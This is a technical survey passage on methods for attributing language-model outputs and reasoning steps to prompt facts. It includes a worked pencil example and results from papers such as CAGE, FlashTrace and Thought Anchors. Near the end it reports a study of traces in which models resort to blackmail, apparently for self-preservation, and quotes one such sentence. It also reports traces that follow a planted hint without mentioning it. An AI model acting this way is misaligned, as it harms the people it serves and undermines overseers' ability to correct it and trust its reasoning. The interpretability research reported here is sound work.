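This identity is a useful check on the calculation, and Nguyen's scores often failed it. The identity also rules out the result that leave-one-out gave for the duplicated fact. If P1 and P5 were the only inputs that changed between the baseline and the full prompt, their scores would have to add up to 3.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calls were enough to approximate the integral. Choosing the baseline, or blank, is harder. It can be zeros, a padding token or an average embedding, and Bau Lab warns that changing it can change the scores dramatically. Most points on the line between a blank and "12" also don't correspond to any word. UDIG, a 2024 variant, follows a path closer to the embeddings of real words.

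Integrated Gradients is the only method of its type that meets a certain set of mathematical requirements, one of which is that two inputs with identical roles and values receive equal credit. Sarpong and Commey point out that such proofs still rest on assumptions, because they fix the type of method and the path in advance. Shapley values meet similar requirements but can assign credit differently. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs rise together in a straight line from 0, the first to 1 and the second to 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is smaller throughout the rise, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

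### Attention weights

At each layer, a transformer updates its representation of a token with a weighted sum of information from the tokens up to that point. The model already computes the attention weights in that sum, so they look like a ready-made explanation.

Attention weights are weak evidence of cause. A high weight on a token has little effect if the information drawn from it is unimportant or later layers don't use it. After a few layers, the representation at the position of "boxes" also contains information from the words before it, so attention to that position isn't necessarily attention to that word. Tests by Jain and Wallace in 2019, summarized in Bau Lab's notes, found that attention weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based importance and that very different weights could produce the same prediction.

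Attention rollout tries to account for the mixing by multiplying the weight matrices of successive layers, but still omits the information the weights are applied to. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well different methods ranked the answer words in a passage above the rest when Llama 3.1-8B answered questions about it. Rollout scored 0.147, barely above the 0.113 of random scores. The paper's own method, MACS, scored 0.601. It takes the strongest attention weight on each token in each layer and multiplies these across layers.

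MACS shows that attention contains useful information, although finding the answer in a passage is easier than establishing what caused a step. MACS also spreads any attention to the model's earlier output evenly over the prompt, which is a flaw when scoring reasoning. If the model attends to the 36 in R1 while writing R2, the shop's opening time would receive as much of that credit as the size of a box.

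Simple attention scores are also more reliable for some models than for others. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues averaged attention over all layers, the scores came close to ContextCite's performance on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and passes its score backwards through the network. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, the contributions in every layer must add up to the logit being explained. At an ordinary layer, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

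$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}} \, R_j.$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ to unit $j$. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

Attention complicates this because it multiplies the attention weights by the values (the information drawn from each token), and both depend on the input. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) divides the relevance equally between the two. It then uses an approximation to pass the weights' share back through softmax, the function that turns raw attention scores into weights that sum to 1. An earlier variant, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and passes all the relevance through the values.

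Achtibat and colleagues report that the method takes about as much computation as one backward pass, and they tested it on models including LLaMa 2 and Mixtral 8x7b. It is still used in work such as *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which computes it as gradient × input with modified gradients. But the rules have to match each type of layer. In *Revisiting LRP* (2025), Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues found that existing versions ignored how transformers encode each token's position, so the relevance did not add up as intended.

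*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, BlackboxNLP workshop, 2025) presents a more fundamental criticism, which is that the equal split can give different scores for the same function depending on where the brackets go. For example, suppose a network multiplies three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, to get 24. If it computes (2 × 3) × 4, the equal split gives 12 to the 4 and 6 to each of the others. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. Leave-one-out gives every input 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

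AttnLRP's scores can change when a model's multiplications are reordered, even if the reordering doesn't change the model's output. An experiment confirmed this in small image classifiers with a simplified form of attention that allows such reordering. The scores for two equivalent versions had a correlation of only 0.79. Ordinary transformers can't be tested directly in this way because they have a softmax between the two multiplications.

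They also compared several methods with leave-one-out on BERT, an older language model they had trained to classify the sentiment of short sentences (SST) and longer film reviews (IMDB).

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

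On the short sentences, ignoring the attention weights more than doubled the agreement, with the largest gains in the middle and later layers. You et al. conclude that AttnLRP's softmax rule is a major source of error. One reason is that softmax spreads weight evenly across the inputs even when none provides useful evidence, and relevance then spreads evenly too.

The case against AttnLRP depends on treating leave-one-out as the standard, which the duplicated pencil fact shows is questionable. Reviews often repeat an opinion, so deleting one of the words expressing it may change the output little even if the model uses all of them. On the same reviews, both relevance methods did much better than leave-one-out in a deletion test. The results show that AttnLRP is a poor substitute for leave-one-out on BERT, but they don't show that it is less faithful than leave-one-out.

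### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, also work backwards from the output, but they keep only the strongest connections. Each representation $y$ in a transformer is a sum of vectors, $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, from attention, other computations and the layer below. The method measures how close each vector comes to the sum:

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\|y\|_1 - \|z_j - y\|_1,\; 0\big),$$

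where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing each proximity by the total gives the importance of that connection. If $y = (3, 1)$ is the sum of $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, their proximities are 3 and 1 and their importances 0.75 and 0.25. Starting from the final representation, the method keeps every connection above a threshold, then repeats the calculation for the representations those connections lead to. The result is a graph of routes back to the input tokens.

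The method needs only one forward run. On a task of predicting which of two people receives an object, it took 5 seconds for 50 examples. An automated method based on patching, which swaps internal values between runs to see what changes, took 8 minutes.

The proximity measure can overlook vectors that cancel each other out. If $(1, 0)$ is the sum of $(5, 0)$, $(-5, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, the third gets all the importance, although removing either of the others would move the result five times as far. The method treats attention weights as constants, so it cannot explain why the model attended to a token. It also starts from the final representation instead of a particular token's score, so its routes don't separate what favoured "36" from what favoured other continuations. *The Same But Different* (2024) reports that the method tends to find generic components and larger graphs than patching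 does. The method seems most useful for suggesting where to investigate further.

### Choosing a method

Most of these methods date from before 2025, and newer work still builds on them. For a model behind a commercial service, removing inputs is often the only option. Leave-one-out is adequate for a short prompt without repetition, and ContextCite is more practical for long contexts. If the weights are available, AttnLRP can score an entire prompt quickly, and the inputs it ranks highest can then be checked with a few removals. In the table, $d$ is the number of units to score.

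| Method | Access needed | Model runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Probability of the existing text | $d + 1$ | Gives no credit to duplicated facts |
| Shapley values | Probability of the existing text | $2^d$ if exact | Cost |
| ContextCite | Probability of the existing text | 32 or more | Linear model fails when many units repeat a fact |
| ReAGent | Next-token probabilities | About 110 to 360 rounds per target token | Depends on the replacement words |
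| Context length probing | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | One per token in the document | Credits only what the later text lacks |
| MExGen | Generated text is enough | A small multiple of $d$ | Text similarity can miss decisive changes |
| Gradient × input | Weights | One forward, one backward | Misses inputs where the output is flat |
| Integrated Gradients | Weights | 20 to 300 gradient calls | Depends on the baseline |
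| Attention weights | Internal values | One forward | Weak evidence of cause |
| AttnLRP | Weights, with rules for each layer type | One forward, one backward | Depends on how the network arranges its calculations |
| Information flow routes | Internal values | One forward | Does not explain a specific token |

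## Tracing influence through the steps back to the prompt

A direct score for the answer "30" gives nearly all the credit to R2, so it doesn't show which facts in the prompt the answer depends on.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured how much of the attribution can go to a model's own reasoning. They gave Qwen-3 8B a puzzle in which it had to follow a chain of assignments, such as "X1 = V" and "X2 = X1", scattered through irrelevant text. It answered correctly both with and without written reasoning. As the reasoning got longer, its share of the attribution rose from about 80 percent to over 90 percent. They also ranked the prompt's tokens by attribution, excluding the reasoning. The top tenth contained 26 percent of the necessary tokens when the model answered directly and below 10 percent when it reasoned first.

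The fall in the second figure is more worrying. If the reasoning had only taken the same share of credit from every prompt token, their ranking would not have changed, so the small amount of credit left on the prompt was evidently in the wrong places. However, both figures come from a single puzzle, and the paper is inconsistent about how it computed the second, naming AttnLRP in the main text but a removal method in the appendix.

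Tang and colleagues found the same problem in a much larger set of conversations between customers and AI agents. In one, an agent promised a customer a full refund from travel insurance. The promise depended on the customer's health and an insurance record, which the agent had already combined into a decision about eligibility. Direct attribution gave the highest score to a later message that confirmed the cancellation and had nothing to do with insurance. Across the conversations, fewer than 20 percent of the annotated sources two links back received any credit.

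They solved this by repeating the attribution on each message it found until they reached something the model had not written. On airline and retail conversations, this raised the share of original sources found from 18 to 87 percent. Language models produced the annotations, with some human checking, and the models that computed the scores had not written these conversations. The result is therefore better evidence of where the information came from than of what caused the agent to act as it did.

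### Adding up every path

CAGE, Walker and Ewetz's method, does this calculation for a whole trace at once. It starts with a table $\mathbf{T}$ of direct influences, with one row for each line the model generated and one column for each line that could influence a later one. Any scoring method can fill the table. With leave-one-out, the pencil problem takes seven runs, one on the full text and one without each of P1 to P4, R1 and R2. Each run that omits a line re-scores all the later lines, so it fills that line's column.

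CAGE then sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its sum:

$$\mathbf{A}_{ij} = \frac{\max(\mathbf{T}_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(\mathbf{T}_{ik}, 0)}.$$

If the raw scores for R2 were 0.2 for each of P1, P2 and P3, 1.4 for P4, and 2 for R1, they would add up to 4. Dividing each score by 4 gives the second row of the table below. All the table's numbers are invented for illustration.

| Line to explain | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | R1 | R2 |
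|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | – |
| R2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.50 | – |
| Answer | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The strength of a path is the product of the weights along it, and a sentence's total influence is the sum over all its paths. P1 has four paths to the answer:

- Directly: 0.02.
- Through R1: 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05.
- Through R2: 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04.
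- Through R1 and then R2: 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.20.

These add up to 0.31 for P1. The same calculation gives 0.26 for P2, 0.105 for P3 and 0.325 for P4. P3, the shop's opening time, has the highest direct influence of the four sentences but the lowest total influence. Nearly two-thirds of P1's total comes from the longest path, which a direct score leaves out.

Listing paths by hand soon becomes impractical, because their number can double with every extra step. Matrix multiplication does the same work. If $\mathbf{A}$ has a row and a column for every line, with zeros in the prompt's rows, then $\mathbf{A}^2$ holds the strengths of all two-link paths, $\mathbf{A}^3$ those of all three-link paths, and so on. The total is

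$$\mathbf{Y} = \mathbf{A} + \mathbf{A}^2 + \mathbf{A}^3 + \dots = \mathbf{A}(\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{A})^{-1},$$

where $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. The series always ends, because text can influence only what comes after it. For the pencil problem it stops at $\mathbf{A}^3$.

The four totals for the prompt add up to 1 because each generated line passes on exactly as much credit as it receives. $\mathbf{Y}$ also contains totals for the steps, such as 0.50 for R1, which count some of the same influence before it is traced all the way back to the prompt. Adding them to the prompt's totals would therefore count that influence twice. To explain several output lines together, CAGE adds their rows of $\mathbf{Y}$.

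Walker and Ewetz give an example in which the prompt contained five facts and asked for three of them, and the output listed the second, third and fifth. They asked which parts of the prompt explained the last two facts in the output. Direct attribution marked the third and fifth facts, while CAGE also marked the second, which the output had listed first. Walker and Ewetz take this as a sign that the model was tracking what it had already listed. That is possible, but CAGE would also mark the second fact if the first line of the list had influenced the later ones in another way, such as by setting their format.

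*Tracing the Evidence* adds up direct and indirect paths in a similar way for models that read images.

### Tracing long outputs quickly

Modern reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer. CAGE usually keeps its table small by working with sentences, but a table of individual tokens would need thousands of rows. FlashTrace, Pan and colleagues' method, avoids computing each row separately. It builds on information flow routes, which measure how close each vector added into a representation is to the resulting sum.

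FlashTrace adds the representations of all the tokens to be explained and scores the sources of that combined vector. This saves work because of how attention operates. A source token $j$ sends the same vector $\mathbf{v}_j$ to every later token $i$, scaled by an attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$. Its contribution to a whole span $S$ is therefore

$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j = \mathbf{v}_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}.$$

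The method can first add the attention weights, which are single numbers, and then process the long vector only once. For $M$ target tokens and a context of $N$ tokens, this reduces the number of vector operations from $O(MN)$ to $O(N)$. The attention weights still require $MN$ additions, but each takes much less computation than a vector operation. With 5,000 target tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the work for each source token in each layer falls from about 20 million basic operations to about 9,000.

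To trace influence through the reasoning, FlashTrace works in hops. It first explains the answer, giving some credit to the prompt and the rest to the reasoning. It then takes the reasoning as the new target, weighting each token by the credit it has just received, and finds the sources of that. If $\mathbf{w}^{(k)}_{\text{prompt}}$ is the credit the prompt receives at hop $k$ and $\rho_k$ is the share that goes to the reasoning, the final scores after $K$ hops are

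$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{final}} = \mathbf{w}^{(0)}_{\text{prompt}} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big(\prod_{j=0}^{k-1} \rho_j\Big)\, \mathbf{w}^{(k)}_{\text{prompt}}.$$

The product ensures that each hop distributes only the credit that earlier hops left on the reasoning. In an idealised version of the pencil problem, the answer's credit is split into 0.10 for the prompt, 0.10 for R1 and 0.80 for R2, so $\rho_0$ is 0.90. One hop passes that 0.90 back to the sources of R1 and R2. P4, for example, receives 0.10 × 0.05 from R1 and 0.80 × 0.35 from R2, which raises its score to 0.305.

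| Credit for the answer | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | Still on the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct influence | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| After one hop | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.085 | 0.305 | 0.40 |
| After two hops, or all paths | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0 |

One hop puts the four sentences in the right order. But it leaves 0.40 on R1, most of which belongs to P1 and P2, so the size of a box looks barely more important than the shop's opening time. Pan and colleagues use one hop in their main experiments because they find it sufficient in practice. That seems optimistic for a long calculation in which each line depends mainly on the one before.

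The real method works on vectors, so its scores would not divide this neatly. It adds the targets together and then measures closeness to the combined vector, so a source's contributions to different targets can cancel. If a source contributes (2, 0) to one target token and (−2, 0) to another, its combined contribution is zero and it receives no credit, although it affected both. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not see it harm their results.

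They report two other problems. When many tokens each provide a little of the evidence, FlashTrace spreads the credit thinly and may rank none of them highly. Formatting and connecting words can receive more credit than their meaning justifies. For tasks like these, they advise treating the scores as a rough guide to where the evidence is.

### Results of deletion tests

Both papers report two measures from deletion tests on the prompt, and lower is better on each measure. RISE is the average probability of the original output as parts of the prompt are removed, and MAS adds a penalty when the size of the scores doesn't match the size of the effect.

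Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the direct scores from five methods, including Integrated Gradients and sentence removal. They used 500 examples each from MorehopQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, and Facts, their own set of list-making tasks like the one above. With Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons, by 11 percent on average. It also did better in every comparison on a set of school maths problems and with two smaller models.

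The scores vary widely across examples. For sentence removal with Qwen 3 8B on MorehopQA, CAGE lowered the average RISE from 0.305 to 0.230, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.09. With 500 examples, these averages are still clearly different. But for context length probing on Facts, the same model's average fell only from 0.185 to 0.184, with a standard deviation of 0.10 for both. The tables do not report how much the improvement varied across examples, so we can't tell from them whether such a small difference is real.

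The 40 comparisons also overlap, because they reuse the same examples and RISE is part of MAS. They are still good evidence that adding indirect influence improves highlights on the prompt. The gains were largest with sentence removal and ReAGent, and often small with gradient-based methods.

FlashTrace's results are more mixed. Pan and colleagues mostly tested it on 100 correctly answered examples per dataset, using Qwen 3 8B. The closest competing method was usually information flow routes, applied to each answer token separately with the results averaged.

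| Dataset | Measure | Information flow routes | FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | RISE | 0.354 | 0.348 |
| MATH | MAS | 0.490 | 0.446 |
| MorehopQA | RISE | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| MorehopQA | MAS | 0.228 | 0.205 |
| Aider | RISE | 0.707 | 0.013 |
| Aider | MAS | 0.773 | 0.173 |

The very large gap on Aider, a set of 133 Python exercises, arises partly because the methods were explaining different things. FlashTrace explained the whole piece of generated code, while the competing versions, according to Pan and colleagues, explained only its last line. Highlights for one line are unlikely to identify everything the rest of the code depended on.

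Information flow routes had a better MAS score than FlashTrace on six of ten tests of retrieval and multi-step tracking in contexts of about 1,000 tokens, and a better RISE score on one, with one tie. FlashTrace had a clearer advantage on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different passages, with a RISE score of 0.033 against 0.074 for information flow routes.

It is unclear how much of FlashTrace's advantage comes from tracing influence through the reasoning. On MorehopQA, it scored 0.127 on RISE with no hops and 0.128 with one, while MAS improved from 0.209 to 0.205. These differences are tiny, though Pan and colleagues call the effect of the first hop significant. Information flow routes scored 0.146 on RISE, so FlashTrace had nearly all of its lead before the first hop, probably from combining the answer tokens before scoring them.

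An exhaustive version of information flow routes, which traces every reasoning token separately, scored 0.116 on RISE and 0.193 on MAS. This was slightly better than FlashTrace, but it took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72. This suggests that following influence through the steps helps, but that FlashTrace loses some of the benefit by merging the whole trace into one target.

FlashTrace's speed advantage over information flow routes depends on the length of the text to explain. For a 5,000-token output, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds and information flow routes took more than 38 minutes, which Pan and colleagues report as a speedup of over 130 times. On HotpotQA questions with 4,096-token contexts and much less text to explain, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds and information flow routes took 12.7. AttnLRP took only 2.6 seconds on these questions but did much worse in the deletion test.

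### Losing negative influence

A sentence can make a step less likely. Suppose the "nine" in P3 competes with the "6" in P4 as the number to subtract, so that removing P3 makes R2 more probable. P3's raw score for R2 would then be negative, perhaps −1. CAGE would change this to zero, so the highlight would not show that the opening time had made a mistake more likely. FlashTrace also sets negative scores to zero, as part of its measure of closeness.

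Discarding negative scores can also hide positive influence. Suppose the model also writes "Maybe subtract 9?" before R2. This remark makes the correct subtraction less likely, and an instruction to ignore irrelevant details makes the remark less likely. If the two links have weights of −0.3 and −0.4, the path through them has a strength of +0.12, so the instruction helps R2 by making a harmful remark less likely. Setting both weights to zero removes this positive influence from the explanation.

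Walker and Ewetz discard negative scores because passing them along can make totals grow very large or keep changing sign. They tested this choice on 100 MorehopQA questions, using sentence removal to fill the table. The scores are for RISE.

| Version | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE as proposed | 0.186 | 0.139 |
| No negative scores, rows not rescaled | 0.212 | 0.183 |
| Raw scores | 0.214 | 0.180 |

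Walker and Ewetz conclude that both steps are essential. However, the last two rows are nearly the same, so keeping negative scores made little difference when the rows were not rescaled. Most of the benefit seems to come from rescaling, though rescaling did not always help. When the table was filled using attention combined with Integrated Gradients, the version without rescaling did slightly better on the 8B model, at 0.346 against 0.351.

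The experiment leaves out the obvious alternative of keeping the signs and dividing each row by the sum of its absolute values. This would keep every prompt sentence's total between −1 and 1. Positive and negative influence could still cancel, but a display could show them in different colours. Walker and Ewetz leave signed graphs to future work.

AttriCoT, a method from Wei and colleagues, already keeps negative scores. It fits a linear equation for the log-probability of each later part of the text. It does not multiply the resulting scores along paths, so it avoids the instability but also doesn't calculate the prompt's total influence on the answer.

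### Multiplying links together

CAGE's path calculation is linear. If P1 provides half the support for R1, and R1 provides half the support for R2, then P1 provides, through R1, a quarter of the support for R2. This is a reasonable way to divide credit, but it may not predict what happens when P1 is missing. R1 is either in the text or not, so removing P1 would not remove half of it. The model might instead write a request for the size of a box, or fill in 10 and get everything after that wrong.

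The path calculation also cannot recover influence that the original scores missed. If the prompt states the size of a box twice, leave-one-out gives both sentences zero for R1, so every path through those links is zero. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge the limits of linear equations and suggest using logical functions such as "either one is enough". A direct check would be to remove two parts together and see whether the effect equals the sum of their separate effects.

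An error in one row can also spread. Suppose the scores for R2 wrongly moved 0.25 of credit from R1 to P3. P3's total influence on the answer would rise from 0.105 to 0.295, ahead of P1 at 0.21, even though the rows for R1 and the answer were still correct. The choice of underlying scores made a large difference when Tang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to trace the airline and retail conversations. On a measure that combines precision and recall for the links between messages, their recursive method scored 52.5 percent with average attention weights but only 20.2 percent with AttnTrace.

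Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that linear approximations already fail when explaining a single token. They give each earlier token $i$ the score

$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma D_i).$$

$M_i$ estimates how much information flows from the token to the target through the layers of the network. $S_i$ measures the curvature of the target's log-probability, or how quickly its gradient changes. $D_i$ measures how much the model's predictions change when the token is masked. Pramanik and colleagues set both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5.

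HETA differs from CAGE and FlashTrace mainly in that it follows paths between layers rather than through the lines the model has written. For the answer "30", it would probably attribute most of the influence to R2 without tracing further back. An analyst could still use HETA's scores to fill CAGE's table, since the scores are never negative.

Curvature is meant to detect influence where the gradient is almost zero, but it can be almost zero in the same places. In one of the paper's examples, the function $\log(1 + e^z)$, the slope at $z = -10$ is only about 0.00005, although raising $z$ to 0 would increase the function to 0.69. The curvature at −10 is also about 0.00005, so the curvature score would also miss the influence, while masking the input would reveal it.

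The formula also measures curvature for each token separately. If an output is the product of two inputs, its curvature in each input alone is zero, because all the nonlinearity comes from their interaction. HETA therefore doesn't measure the interactions that matter most when a step combines two facts.

HETA nevertheless did much better than the other methods in the paper's tests, which alter inputs according to their scores and measure how the model's predictions change. On one dataset with GPT-J 6B, it scored 10.3, and the next best method scored 2.05. Some of this advantage may arise because HETA's score is itself partly based on masking inputs and measuring the change. HETA also needs more time and memory than simpler methods. For Llama-3.1-70B, Pramanik and colleagues calculated curvature in only the last six layers.

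### Keeping the total at one

Dividing every row by its sum assumes that each line has a fixed amount of credit to pass back. FlowTracer, the method in *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026), also conserves credit, but it sends the credit forwards from the question and ensures that all of it reaches the answer.

FlowTracer treats attention weights as links between tokens, where $W_{ik}$ is the link from token $i$ to a later token $k$. Much of what a token influences may lead nowhere, such as an idea the model abandons. The method therefore works backwards from the answer to calculate $h(i)$, the amount of influence from token $i$ that eventually reaches it, and then reweights each link:

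$$h(i) = \sum_{k > i} W_{ik}\,h(k), \qquad W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}.$$

The new weights on the links leaving each token add up to 1, and links to dead ends get almost no weight. FlowTracer then gives every token in the question an equal share of flow and measures how much passes through each later token.

With the weights from the pencil problem, $h$ is 0.31 for P1 and 0.105 for P3, the same as their total influence in CAGE. But FlowTracer uses these values only to reweight the links. All four prompt sentences, including the one about the shop's opening time, start with a flow of 0.25. About 0.47 of the flow then passes through R1 and 0.76 through R2. The result describes how important the steps are as connections, not which facts in the prompt the answer needed.

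That suits FlowTracer's purpose of deciding which tokens should receive more credit when training a model to reason. Dong and colleagues gave 50 percent more credit to the 40 percent of tokens with the most flow. This raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on five sets of maths problems to 43.4 percent, from 39.4 percent when every token received equal credit.

They also tested whether high-flow tokens affected the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, they blocked attention to 20 percent of the tokens and had Qwen3-4B generate the rest again. The answer changed in 45.9 percent of cases when they blocked the tokens with the most flow, 29.5 percent when they blocked random tokens, and 14.9 percent when they blocked the tokens with the least flow. Many high-flow tokens are punctuation marks, line breaks and mathematical symbols. Blocking them clearly disrupts the reasoning, but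 this doesn't show that they carry its content.

The exact amounts of flow were less reliable than the ranking. When Dong and colleagues used the amounts directly as training weights for Qwen3-4B, average accuracy was 28.7 percent. It was 39.4 percent when they gave the top 40 percent of tokens the same fixed increase, and 37.1 percent when they gave all tokens equal credit. A few tokens with extremely high flow dominated the training when the amounts were used directly.

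Conserving credit also hides how much the prompt mattered overall. Suppose that removing R2 lowers the answer's log-probability by 4, removing R1 lowers it by 0.5, removing P3 by 0.2, and removing each of the other sentences by 0.1. Dividing these effects by their total of 5 gives the answer's row in the pencil table. Suppose another model has memorised the puzzle, so that every effect is a hundred times smaller. Dividing those effects by their total of 0.05 gives the same row.

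If the other rows also matched, the highlights for the two models would be identical, even though the second model barely used the prompt. A simple precaution is to display each row's original total beside its shares. Here the totals would be 5 and 0.05, so readers would know not to take the second highlight seriously.

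## Measuring which reasoning steps mattered

A reasoning model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits each and got 20. Then it proposed converting the number to decimal, calculated 419,430, and worked out that this needs 19 binary digits. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. The model got 19 directly from the calculation, but it might never have done the calculation without first proposing the conversion. Whether the proposal or the calculation mattered more depends on how the analyst defines importance.

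The example comes from *Thought Anchors*, which compares several definitions on the same traces. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B generated the traces while working on ten competition problems from the MATH dataset, each of which it solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. There was one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences, and another language model labelled each sentence by its function, such as planning, recalling a fact, computing or expressing doubt.

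### Stopping the model or letting it continue

*Forced-answer importance* measures how a sentence changes the answer the model would give if it had to stop there. The analyst cuts the trace just before the sentence, adds "Therefore, the final answer is", and collects 100 answers, then repeats this with the cut just after the sentence. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers.

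Computation sentences scored highest on average. A calculation can supply the answer immediately, while a plan helps only after the model has followed it. On the binary problem, this measure missed the proposal to convert to decimal because the model had not yet done the conversion.

*Counterfactual importance* lets the model finish instead:

1. Keep the trace up to and including sentence $S_i$, and have the model write 100 continuations, each ending in an answer $A$.
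2. Cut the trace just before $S_i$, and have the model write 100 continuations that start with a new sentence $T_i$ and end in an answer $A'$.
3. Discard every continuation in which $T_i$ means nearly the same as $S_i$.
4. Compare the remaining answers with those from step 1:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big].$$

On this measure, planning sentences and expressions of doubt, including backtracking, scored higher than computations and recalled facts. The smaller R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed the same pattern. On the binary problem, accuracy across the continuations declined as the model settled on 20, then rose sharply when it proposed the conversion.

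The filter in step 3 may explain some of this. It compares numerical representations of the two sentences, and "12 × 3 = 36" and "12 × 3 = 38" would probably count as nearly the same. If so, the filter discards many of the continuations in which the model got the calculation wrong, which would make computations look less important than they are. Comparing the numbers directly would be worth trying for mathematical sentences.

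### Necessary steps and decisive steps

A step can have low counterfactual importance even though the model needs it. Suppose the pencil model rarely reaches 30 without first working out that Ana bought 36 pencils. With R1 ("12 × 3 = 36.") in place, 95 of 100 continuations end with the answer 30.

The analyst now cuts R1 and samples 100 new continuations. In 90 of them the model immediately writes the multiplication again, so the filter discards them. The other ten start differently, perhaps with "Ana has 3 boxes", but most of them reach 36 a sentence later, and nine answer 30. The importance of R1 is therefore

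$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.95} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.05} \approx 0.02.$$

R1 scores almost zero because the model would have written the same idea anyway. Macar and colleagues address this with *counterfactual++ importance*, which uses only continuations in which the removed idea never reappears. If only 20 percent of those continuations end with the answer 30, R1's score rises to 1.91.

| Continuations | Answer 30 | Other answers | Importance of R1 |
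|---|---|---|---|
| R1 kept | 95% | 5% | – |
| R1 replaced, but free to reappear | 90% | 10% | 0.02 |
| 36 never appears | 20% | 80% | 1.91 |

Suppose the model had begun with "Giving away means subtracting", and that without this planning sentence it would misread P4 and answer 42 in half of its continuations. The sentence would have an ordinary counterfactual importance of 0.83, about forty times that of R1. It is decisive because it changes which answer the model reaches, but deleting it once R2 is in the text would probably have little effect on the answer. R1 is necessary but not decisive. Decisive steps are the ones to look for when steering the model, while checking the argument requires the necessary ones.

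The example also shows how noisy these scores can be. If one more of the ten continuations had given a wrong answer, R1 would have scored 0.14 instead of 0.02. *Thought Anchors* warns that scores become unreliable when fewer than about ten continuations survive the filter. Computation sentences are especially prone to this problem because the model tends to replace them with similar ones.

Macar and colleagues applied their measure to a test scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. They collected 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four models. They also measured each sentence's *resilience*, the number of times they had to resample before its content stopped reappearing. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" stopped reappearing after about one to four rounds and had an importance of only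 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail scored higher. The ordinary counterfactual measure had shown little difference between these types of sentence.

The high scores for planning may be inflated. In a continuation that never mentions a threat, the model has probably already chosen another course, so selecting such continuations also selects for a different outcome. Because this bias would tend to raise scores, the near-zero result for self-preservation is more convincing. But that result concerns only written statements about self-preservation, and a model could still have that motive without writing it down.

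Influence can also be spread over so many steps that none is decisive. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. For 40 questions, they chose a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then pasted longer and longer portions of it after the same question without the hint. The share of continuations giving the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no jump at any one sentence. The hint also made the model less likely to reconsider, with "Wait" appearing 30 percent less often. Someone ranking the steps of such a trace could easily conclude that none mattered much, although together they carried the bias.

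### Attention from later steps

Resampling takes a lot of compute, so *Thought Anchors* also tests whether attention weights can be used to identify the same steps. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights. For each head, the researchers averaged the weights between every pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four later in the text.

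Some attention heads, which the researchers call *receiver heads*, focus on a few earlier sentences, and different heads often focus on the same ones. They attend most to sentences about planning, doubt and checking, and very little to computation. This partly matches the resampling results, but checking sentences had fairly low counterfactual importance.

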